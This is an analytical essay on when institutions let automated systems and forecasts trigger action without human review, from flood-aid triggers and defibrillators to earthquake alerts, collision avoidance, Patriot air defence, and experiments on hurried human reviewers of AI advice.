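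The evacuation reduced people's exposure to radiation, and on 12 March nobody could rule out a much larger release. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that everyone should have stayed just because radiation caused few deaths compared with these. But the same trigger should have led to different actions for different people. A healthy family can leave at once, while a patient on a drip may be safer behind thick walls, with staff and supplies, until an ambulance is at the door and another hospital has a bed ready. Planners can agree this in advance for each ward, but a doctor has little chance to arrange it once buses are waiting outside.

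### Releasing aid on a forecast

A false alarm does much less harm when the action is giving money to poor families, which has made floods and storms a good setting for triggers. According to the Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *Plan Development*, National Red Cross societies write formal plans called Early Action Protocols, which must define the expected impact, the trigger, who does what and where the money comes from. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) approves the funding in advance for up to five years. The money also pays for storing supplies near the danger and keeping staff ready every year, according to IFRC's *Anticipatory Pillar of the DREF*.

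Aid planners say they have acted "in vain" when no disaster follows. To design triggers for the Uganda Red Cross, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues (2016) asked staff how often they would accept this for each action, then looked for the forecast probability that kept within the limit. The staff accepted acting in vain up to about half the time. If forecasts are well calibrated, a 50 per cent threshold keeps within that limit, and the share of actions taken in vain is usually lower because some forecasts are well above the threshold. Half is a reasonable limit for soap and water containers, which remain useful for the next flood, but it would be far too high for moving bedridden patients, as the cost-loss model implies.

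A threshold that is crossed often also costs more. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Financing the Forecast-Based Early Action Protocols* models how the risk of the Red Cross fund running out depends on how often triggers fire and whether they tend to fire together. One season of extreme weather could set off several countries' protocols, and the fund might run out before it had paid for them all.

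The largest early test came in Bangladesh in 2020. Before the monsoon, the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN, examined how the proposed triggers would have performed in past years, and the agencies revised their thresholds as a result. The United Nations' *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) records that UN officials in Bangladesh endorsed the plan on 25 June and that the UN's emergency relief chief approved it the next day. Events then moved quickly:

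- On 4 July a European flood forecasting system, GloFAS, gave more than a 50 per cent chance of a severe flood on the Jamuna river between 14 and 16 July. The UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million so that three agencies could prepare.
- On 11 July Bangladesh's own flood forecasters predicted that the river would pass the agreed level at the Bahadurabad gauge, which was the trigger to deliver the aid.
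- Within five days, the World Food Programme (WFP) sent cash to almost 23,000 households, according to Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*.

Both forecasts came from conventional models of weather and rivers. Anticipation Hub (2021) reports a smaller first release, $2.8 million within four hours, which may be only part of the allocation. The two steps resemble the provisional actions described earlier. A false alarm on 4 July would have wasted some preparation, and the agencies waited for a better forecast before handing anything out.

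Each household received 4,500 taka (about $53), enough to buy roughly two weeks of food. WFP's help came 100 days earlier than in its response to the 2019 floods, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*. Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response* reports that the programme's three agencies directly reached 321,715 people, fewer than the 390,000 planned, and that one lesson was to store supplies near the river beforehand.

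The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The importance of being timely in climate disaster response* summarises what it calls the first large, rigorous evaluation of such payments. Researchers surveyed about 9,000 households and compared those that received the cash with similar ones that did not. Recipients were 36 per cent less likely to have gone a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were still eating better and had taken on less high-cost debt.

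The evaluators conclude, in a piece for the Center for Global Development, that speed is crucial. That is plausible, since a family can use money before a flood to move its animals or buy food while the shops are open. But comparing households that received cash with households that received none mainly shows that cash helped, and is weaker evidence of how much less it would have helped a month later. The flood also did come, and was one of the worst in three decades, so this case cannot show how agencies or donors would react after paying out for a flood that never came.

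Since 2022, the Red Cross has also offered a simplified protocol. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) found growing interest in using it for dangers other than weather, partly because its requirements for forecasts and triggers are less strict. The looser requirements let a Red Cross society with little forecasting data make a plan, but they also make it harder to predict how often the plan will be activated for a disaster that doesn't happen. The review also found that it is often unclear whether a society is acting early or responding to a disaster already under way.

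### AI forecasts as triggers

AI models can now supply the kind of forecast that released the money in Bangladesh. Nearing and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google, trained a model on river records from around the world. Its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, GloFAS's same-day estimates. UN planners have since used Google's flood forecasts in a trigger for Adamawa state in Nigeria.

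Five extra days of warning can be worth more than a review, because they give people more time to act. But planners have few severe floods to use in setting the threshold. Twenty years of records contain about four floods of a size that occurs once in five years. If the model would have raised eight alarms over those years, and floods followed four of them, half its alarms were correct, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. If the model was trained on the same twenty years, even that estimate is too favourable, so planners should test it on years or rivers that its developers kept out of the training data.

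Updating the AI model can also change when money is released, without anyone having decided that it should. A new version may give a 60 per cent chance of flooding where the old one gave 45, so with a threshold of 50 per cent, money would be released in weather that previously released none. Planners can keep the old version running for the trigger, or repeat the test on past floods before they switch.

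To use a language model as a trigger, planners would also have to settle the wording of the question and the choice of documents in advance, which would make the model a narrow detector.

### When a trigger fails

Some emergencies fit no category on the list. In August 2024, flash floods in eastern Bangladesh affected more than five million people. The UN's plan covered the Jamuna, in a different part of the country, so the eastern floods could not meet its triggers. IFRC's *Anticipatory Action for Population Movement* describes a harder case, in which people leave their homes for a mixture of reasons that develop over time, so no single forecast can serve as the trigger. An organisation that reviews only its activations will miss these failures, because they are disasters on dates when no trigger was logged.

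Nuclear plants have a partial remedy. NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, publishes the method for writing action levels. In this method, each emergency class includes an entry for other conditions that the emergency director judges serious enough to justify a declaration. This lets the director act on an accident that nobody foresaw. If the log records frequent use of this entry, the list needs new categories.

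A trigger can also fail because the model behind it makes a wrong assumption. Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. A conventional computer model used satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought would affect, and the payment depended on that estimate. The model estimated about 21,000 people, too few to release any money, while the government estimated that more than six million needed food. The model assumed that farmers grew a slow-maturing maize, but many had switched to a faster one, which needed rain at different times. After a field survey, the agency corrected the assumption and agreed in November 2016 to pay about $8 million, seven months after Malawi's president had declared a disaster.

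The gap between the model's figure and reports from the villages revealed the mistake. A reviewer who checked only whether the figure had crossed the threshold would have missed it, because the rainfall data were not the problem. An organisation can look for this failure by recording the harm after every event, including those that did not meet the trigger, and checking whether the measure rises and falls with the harm. It can also let field staff ask for a review when their reports contradict the reading.

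The third failure is delay by the people who should declare the emergency. At 4:45 p.m. on 11 March 2011, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi told the government that emergency cooling had failed, which met the legal condition for a nuclear emergency. The industry minister took the declaration to the prime minister, Naoto Kan, about an hour later. Kan asked questions about the law and the state of the plant, left for a meeting with other party leaders, and issued the declaration at 7:03 p.m. Once the legal condition was met, there was little left to decide, but the procedure still required approval from Kan, who had other demands on his time.

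Delay is the easiest failure to find afterwards, if the organisation records both when the reading crossed the threshold and when someone declared the emergency. A record of the declaration alone would make the response in Tokyo look more than two hours faster than it was. American plants also measure the interval in drills, and report to the NRC the share of classifications and notifications that staff completed correctly and on time. Drill results probably overstate how well staff would do in a real emergency, because in a drill they know that an emergency is coming and lose nothing by declaring one.

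## Letting a machine act without review

At a nuclear plant, a person still has to declare the emergency. In a few other settings, even 15 minutes would be far too long, so institutions let a machine's output take effect before anyone has checked it.

When no review can finish inside the window, the only choices are to act on the estimate or ignore it. By the warehouse calculation, acting is better when the odds that the danger is real exceed the harm of acting on a false estimate divided by the net benefit of acting on a true one. If acting on a false estimate does a tenth of the harm that acting on a true one prevents, odds of one to ten are enough. Nobody can work out those odds in the seconds available, so someone has to establish them beforehand. The systems that institutions allow to act alone mostly meet five conditions:

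- The machine has one narrow task.
- Someone has measured how often it is wrong at that task.
- A false alarm does little harm compared with a miss.
- The window is too short for a person to improve the decision.
- Experts examine the system before anyone relies on it, and examine its errors afterwards.

This list describes what defibrillators, earthquake alerts and collision-avoidance systems have in common. No law sets it out. Armed forces use automatic air defence even though a false alarm can kill people.

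### Defibrillators

In many cardiac arrests the heart quivers instead of pumping, a condition called ventricular fibrillation. An electric shock can restore a normal rhythm, but the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 per cent for each minute without a shock or chest compressions. Valenzuela and colleagues (2000) studied casinos where security officers carried defibrillators. Among people in ventricular fibrillation whose collapse someone saw, 74 per cent survived if the first shock came within three minutes, and 49 per cent if it came later.

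An automated external defibrillator lets a bystander give that shock. The bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the machine analyses the heart's electrical activity for several seconds. If it finds a rhythm that a shock can treat, it charges and enables the shock button. Bystanders can refuse to press the button, but they cannot judge the rhythm themselves or force a shock when the button is disabled. Some models give a warning and then deliver the shock automatically. Using the device takes very little skill. In a mock cardiac arrest run by Gundry and colleagues (1999), children of about 11 who had never used one took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock, compared with 67 seconds for ambulance staff.

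An American Heart Association task force set accuracy goals for the analysis in 1997. Manufacturers test their software on recordings that specialists have already classified.

| Rhythm in the recording | Right decision | Share the machine must get right | Fewest recordings in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ventricular fibrillation | Shock | More than 90% | 200 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast beat | Shock | More than 75% | 50 |
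| Normal rhythm | No shock | More than 99% | 100 |
| Flat line | No shock | More than 95% | 100 |

The goals are strictest where an error would do the most harm. A shock can stop a heart that is beating normally, but it does little further damage to one that has already stopped. The goal for detecting fibrillation can be lower because the machine repeats its analysis about every two minutes and may catch fibrillation it missed earlier.

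Zijlstra and colleagues (2017) checked how the devices performed in real emergencies in the Netherlands, using 3,310 analyses from 1,114 recordings. The devices detected 99 per cent of clear fibrillation and correctly withheld a shock in 98 per cent of the rhythms that did not need one. Of 1,091 recommendations to shock, 44 were wrong. The researchers traced 28 of these to the people using the device, who can distort the reading by moving the patient, and 15 to the device itself. Only two of the 44 changed the patient's rhythm.

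People also prevented shocks that the machine had recommended. In 59 cases no shock followed, mostly because someone removed the device or switched it off, and eight times because the user pressed the off button by mistake. Some users may have been handing the patient over to an ambulance crew. Even so, the machines wrongly advised against a shock only 26 times, so requiring a person to press the button probably prevented more shocks than the software's errors did.

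These figures apply to patients who have collapsed. The instructions tell bystanders to attach the pads only to someone who is unconscious and not breathing normally, and such patients are far more likely than the general population to have a treatable rhythm. Bystanders decide when to use the machine, although they cannot check its result.

A defibrillator that can analyze heart rhythms accurately is no help if it does not switch on. The US Food and Drug Administration received about 72,000 reports of defibrillator failures between 2005 and 2014, and found that many were caused by problems with design, manufacturing and poorly controlled components. In 2015 it began requiring manufacturers to provide evidence that the devices were safe and effective, and to get approval before selling them. By then, Americans had been relying on defibrillators in public places for years.

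### ShakeAlert

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, uses the fact that an earthquake's first waves are faster and weaker than the ones that do most damage. A warning passes through four steps without human review:

1. Seismometers near the earthquake detect the first waves, which travel at about 6 kilometres a second, and send their readings to processing centres.
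2. Software there looks for several stations that detect shaking at nearly the same time, and estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude.
3. It then estimates how strongly the ground will shake in each area, and publishes a message if the figures pass set thresholds.
4. Phone companies, the MyShake app and the federal emergency alert system send the warning to people in the affected area.

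The network has nearly 1,700 stations of its own and also takes data from neighbouring states (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). On 9 December 2024, a real earthquake of magnitude 5.7 struck about 63 kilometres east of Carson City, Nevada. According to ShakeAlert's record, the first message went out 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, with the correct magnitude and a location about 5 kilometres off. The stronger waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so by then they had covered about 57 kilometres. Carson City had less than two seconds left, not counting the time the message took to reach phones. A ten-second review by a seismologist would have made the alert useless there, although San Francisco, more than 300 kilometres away, would still have had over a minute.

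Almost a year later, on 4 December 2025, phones in the same region and as far away as San Francisco received a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains that the software had misread data from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border. Three of the false readings came from malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres, so they were not independent evidence of an earthquake. The fourth came from a faulty seismometer and the fifth from ordinary noise in a built-up area. Software safeguards that should have rejected these signals failed.

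Christie Rowe, who directs Nevada's seismological laboratory, told Graff that a faulty power system at one station had contributed to the false alert. The alert also led to a political dispute. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked it to federal cuts and layoffs, while the Interior Department said the cause was purely technical. The January analysis supports the department on the immediate causes, but it does not cover whether more staff or maintenance would have prevented them.

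Staff removed the earthquake from the USGS website within moments and temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations. Disconnecting them reduced the risk of another false alert but would probably have made the system slower to detect a real earthquake there. In a letter, five members of Congress asked whether the agency was considering further checks before public alerts (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). USGS responded in its preliminary findings with plans to change how the software recognises and handles false triggers. It did not propose adding a human check and said that detection and delivery must remain extremely fast.

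The false alert was the first since the system began warning the public in October 2019, according to a Berkeley scientist who works on it. One error in about six years is a good record but a small sample. If such errors occur at random, the long-run rate could be anywhere from one in about 240 years to almost one a year. The count leaves out delivery mistakes, such as a MyShake test that woke users at 3:19 a.m. because someone had confused two time zones.

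For most people, acting on a false earthquake alert means a few seconds under a table. A false alert is more disruptive when it controls equipment. The BART railway around San Francisco automatically slows its trains when it receives an alert, which delays passengers but is still easy to reverse.

### Google's phone network

Google's system uses phones as the sensors. A stationary Android phone can detect shaking and send a signal with its approximate location to Google's servers, which look for many such signals spreading outwards as they would in an earthquake. This allows countries with few seismometers to have alerts. In the three ShakeAlert states, Google passes on ShakeAlert's warnings instead.

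Allen and colleagues (2025), who include Google staff, reported that the phone network had issued alerts for 1,279 events by March 2024. Three were false. Thunderstorms caused two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third. Each false alert had one cause that affected many phones, so more phones would not have prevented it. In February 2025, after the study period, Google sent a false alert to people in Brazil, apologised and switched the system off there.

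The worst known error by Google's system was an underestimate. At 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey. It was the first of two large earthquakes that day, which together killed more than 55,000 people in Turkey and Syria. The system estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. An earthquake three units of magnitude smaller releases about 1/30,000 as much energy.

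Google has two levels of alert. "Take Action" sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone, while "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification that would not wake most people. The BBC reported in July 2025 that the system sent 469 Take Action alerts for the first earthquake, although Google estimated that 10 million people were close enough to need one. About half a million people received the Be Aware alert.

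Google later changed its software and reran it on the data from Turkey. The new version would have sent the strong alert to 10 million phones. This is encouraging, but it was not an independent test, because the engineers already knew which earthquake the old version had got wrong. They published these details more than two years after the disaster. Other countries that relied on the system in the meantime could have used the details to decide how far to depend on it.

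The system's low rate of false alerts, three in 1,279, doesn't reflect its failure in Turkey, where it detected the earthquake but seriously underestimated it. Evaluations of automatic warning systems need to count serious underestimates as misses.

### Collision avoidance

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. If another aircraft gets too close, TCAS first alerts the pilots to look for it. If the danger grows, TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The software follows fixed rules. On most aircraft the pilot carries out the instruction by hand and should start within about five seconds, which leaves no time for discussion.

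On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
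| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people aboard |

The controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his own collision alarm and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to call him, but could not get through.

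The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Germany's accident investigators (2004) found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid.

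There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft passed about 135 metres apart after a controller confused them and one crew obeyed him instead of TCAS. The sudden manoeuvres injured about 100 people. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot says the conflict is over.

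The machine takes precedence partly because its information is fresher. TCAS updates about once a second, while a controller's radar picture can be several seconds old. The more important reason is that the units in the two aircraft coordinate their advice. Overriding one unit makes the other's advice dangerous, so a veto that seems safe from inside one cockpit can cause the collision. The rule would make less sense for a machine whose advice did not depend on what others were doing.

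Pilots give stall and ground-proximity warnings priority over TCAS instructions, because TCAS does not account for terrain below a descending aircraft. Engineers also improved the system's ability to reverse its advice when one crew does the opposite of what it was instructed to do, since the system still has to work when people break the rule of precedence.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. Its conventional software classifies each object from features such as speed and path. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

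On 23 March a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry (2004) found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The electronic signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working, and the Patriot crew lacked some of their communications equipment, so they could not see what other units knew. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

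The board also found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. They covered the many types in use around the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. Even an object that closely matched the criteria was unlikely to be such a missile in that place and month, and someone could have tightened the criteria before the war.

Ten days later a Patriot unit shot down an American Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that was not there. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer in charge had ordered the launchers made ready but had not decided to fire. The launchers were in automatic mode, so they fired as soon as they were ready. In between, an American F-16 pilot had attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. No one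 was hurt in that attack.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had successfully engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. A system that mistook one flight in 5,000 for a missile would have produced about eight false targets alongside the nine real ones. The task force criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also criticised training that taught operators to trust the software.

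A working identification signal, a radio link to other units or a tighter definition of the threat would have reduced Patriot's errors without slowing its response to a real missile. The Tornado's attackers had a minute, which was long enough for someone on a radio link to ask whether a British aircraft was on its way home. Patriot's defenders can argue that if each of the nine missiles would have killed twenty soldiers, even several mistaken launches might have killed fewer people than never firing. But that argument compares automatic fire only with no defence, and leaves out a defence with these safeguards.

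### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every shot. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before the military develops it, and a similar group must approve it before units receive it.

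Autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that are too fast or too numerous. These weapons may select only materiel targets, such as missiles and drones. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. All of these weapons must still go through realistic testing and ordinary approval, and must give operators a clear way to switch them off. If they cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, they must end it or prompt for more input.

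This compromise keeps a person on the loop, though that person may have no time to intervene. It is not unusual internationally. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that dozens of armed forces already used autonomous weapons such as missile defences, and that these were broadly accepted. Limiting targets to materiel gives less protection than it seems to, because a crewed aircraft is presumably materiel too. Both Patriot shootdowns began when software either mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile or reported a missile that did not exist.

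The directive, which dates from 2012, is under revision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as its latest update. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. The deadline was 3 September, and public reporting does not establish whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the exemptions in the 2023 text may have changed.

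A Senate committee's proposal would require a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected targets, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 2023 directive applies only to weapon systems, which seems to leave out software that only proposes a list of targets for people to approve. A House committee wants to close that gap by extending the directive to mission planning, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. After Minab, that seems the more urgent change, because an error in a list can affect many strikes even if a person approves each one.

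The Pentagon is shortening some of the checks done before units receive a weapon. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to weigh the risk of delay when they consider counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information. If testing suggests a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant temporary approval while others finish the paperwork. The department issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

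The memo leaves the rules on using the equipment unchanged, and avoiding repeated reviews of the same system is sensible. Temporary approval is also a provisional action, so it depends on someone finishing the review. But if the machine will act in seconds, the review before deployment may be the only one that can prevent a mistake. Saving a month on that review is riskier than it would be for equipment whose operators have time to think.

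### Estimates from general-purpose AI

A general-purpose model such as a chatbot usually does not meet the conditions that justify letting a defibrillator act alone, though an organisation can change how it uses the model.

| Condition | Does a general-purpose model's estimate meet it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Rarely, since users ask whatever they need to know | Fix the question, the input and the permitted answers |
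| Measured error rate | Only on questions that someone has tested | Test it on past cases, and again after each update |
| Cheap false alarm | Depends on the action | Connect it only to small, reversible steps |
| Window too short for people | Seldom | Use the time for a check |
| Scrutiny before and after | Developers test the model, but rarely for this use | Record every answer and compare it with what happened |

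According to the public account, the report about the Chinese ship's cargo met none of these conditions. The analyst's question was open-ended, nobody is known to have measured the chatbot's errors on such questions, and there was time to read the manifest before an armed boarding.

A fire service could do better with the same kind of model. Suppose it receives text messages in dozens of languages and uses the model only to decide whether each one reports a fire. When the model classifies a message as a fire report, the system sends one fire engine, which a dispatcher can recall. The service could test the model on several thousand old messages and check its mistakes every week. A translator could sometimes read a message in the time available, but on a night with hundreds of messages, the wait for a translator could use up that time. This system could meet all five conditions, because the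 service would be using a general-purpose model for one narrow task.

The need for speed alone is a poor reason to skip the other conditions. An attack on a computer network can spread in seconds, so a hospital may want a model to disconnect infected machines without asking. The hospital can allow this for office laptops, because disconnecting one does little harm and is easy to undo. It can still block the model from disconnecting the intensive care unit's monitors, because that could kill someone, however fast the attack spreads.

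Scrutiny after deployment may be the hardest condition to keep meeting, because it costs money for as long as the system runs. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials on ten American military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would monitor them continuously once they were in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the Pentagon's AI guidelines could employ ten people but had filled three of the posts by February. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage. But researchers know about a defibrillator's errors because they collected its recordings, and they will have nothing comparable to study from a project without monitoring.

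The Pentagon lets a machine fire at an incoming missile, but it has stricter rules for AI-generated code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a policy introduced in September 2026 treats such code as unverified input and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. The two rules are consistent because a missile arrives in seconds, while code can wait for review.

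## What a hurried reviewer adds

A person who checks a machine's output can override correct answers as well as catch errors. Users of the Dutch defibrillators, for example, sometimes prevented a recommended shock. Even when someone has time to intervene, an organisation has to ask whether a person with seconds or minutes will improve on the machine's output.

### How good the reviewer has to be

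Suppose a machine is right in a share m of cases. A reviewer corrects a share k of its wrong answers but overturns a share w of its right ones. The final answer is then right in this share of cases:

m(1 − w) + (1 − m)k

A hurried reviewer improves on the machine alone only if k/w is greater than m/(1 − m), where m is the share of answers the machine gets right, k is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. When the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of the wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of the right ones would lower that machine's accuracy to 89.5 per cent, but would raise a 70 per cent machine's accuracy to 78.5 per cent.

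This counts every mistake equally. If letting an error through does ten times as much harm as overturning a right answer, reviewing a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time is worthwhile as long as the reviewer is at least about as likely to catch an error as to spoil a right answer. Even a mediocre check can therefore be worth having before an armed boarding. Hurry can make the reviewer catch fewer errors (lower k), spoil more right answers (higher w), or both.

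### Experiments against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving some of their 316 participants a timer while they solved the alien-medicine puzzles. The timer showed a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle but did not cut anyone off. The AI gave the best answer 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw its advice along with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could revise after seeing it.

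| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Score when the advice came first | 77% | 74% |
| Score when people answered first | 79% | 76% |
| Followed poor advice when it came first | 41% | 59% |
| Followed poor advice after answering first | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per puzzle when the advice came first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per puzzle when people answered first | 79 | 55 |

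Under time pressure, people followed poor advice much more often when it came first, yet their scores barely fell. The advice was usually good, and accepting it saved time. Hurried people still scored slightly higher than the 70 per cent the AI would have scored alone. Most of that gain came from participants who were less inclined to accept poor advice. This tendency was stable enough that behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted behaviour in the last ten.

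Specialists also relied on AI more under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate shown. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown and blurred as time ran out. The experts could still answer late. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

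The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with AI than without it, even under the countdown. But the result looks worse at the 25 per cent line, which determines whether a sample has enough tumour cells for a certain genetic test. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved across that line to the AI's side. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. They abandoned right answers in about 7 per cent of assessments both with and without the countdown, but their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it.

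No group made both estimates without AI, so some of those 38 may have been experts who would have changed their minds anyway. Still, the 7 per cent is in line with other medical research. Rosbach and colleagues cite one review in which clinicians gave up a correct judgement for a machine's wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases, and another which found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26 per cent.

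Hurry can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. In the timed part, a correct answer earned a bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

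The time limit did the most harm among workers who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. They became less likely to accept the AI's answer when it would have corrected them, and less likely to reject it when it was wrong. The explanations didn't help them tell whether the AI was right, because ChatGPT could write one for either verdict on the same review. The workers also hurried more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds per review with a 30-second limit, compared with about 30 seconds without one. A countdown can therefore lead reviewers to use less time than an emergency allows.

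### Why the results conflict

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) reports that people agreed with an AI more often when they had more time for their final answer. Participants worked on spatial puzzles and estimated how many objects they saw. They answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task.

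The contradiction with the other experiments partly reflects when people were hurried. If the AI's advice is on the screen from the start, a short deadline leaves people less time to form their own view, and they may accept the AI's. If they have already answered before seeing the advice, a short deadline leaves less time to reconsider, and they may keep their answer. In both cases, people under pressure stay close to the first answer they had. This explanation doesn't fully fit Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, in which people who answered first also followed poor advice slightly more often with the timer. However, that timer put pressure on both their first answer and their decision whether to change it.

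The word "reliance" also covers different things. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, summarises earlier research as showing that having enough time after receiving the AI's advice reduces blind acceptance of it. People with more time could still follow the AI more often overall, if they accept more of its good advice and less of its bad advice. A count of how often they agree with the AI does not separate good advice from bad. For an emergency service, the useful figures are k and w, measured separately.

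In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute periods with and without the timer and found no clear increase in reliance on poor advice. Participants who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, and this carryover blurred the comparison. Among the pathology experts, those with more years in the job relied less on the AI.

Reviewers who take longer are not always more accurate. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 online participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in 40 images of virtual creatures, with no time limit and with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of the images. Some participants read that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus for inaccurate work. Others read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50. The second group took longer over each image but was no more accurate,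 and made more mistakes on the images that the AI got wrong.

Johnson also found that, when the stakes were low, people who spent longer on an image were more likely to keep a correct answer that the AI disputed. This pattern weakened or reversed when the stakes were high. The study didn't assign people to spend longer, so the images that took the most time may have been the hardest. But extra time seems to help only if reviewers can use it, for example to look up a record. If they only keep looking at the same image and advice, they may talk themselves into agreeing with the AI.

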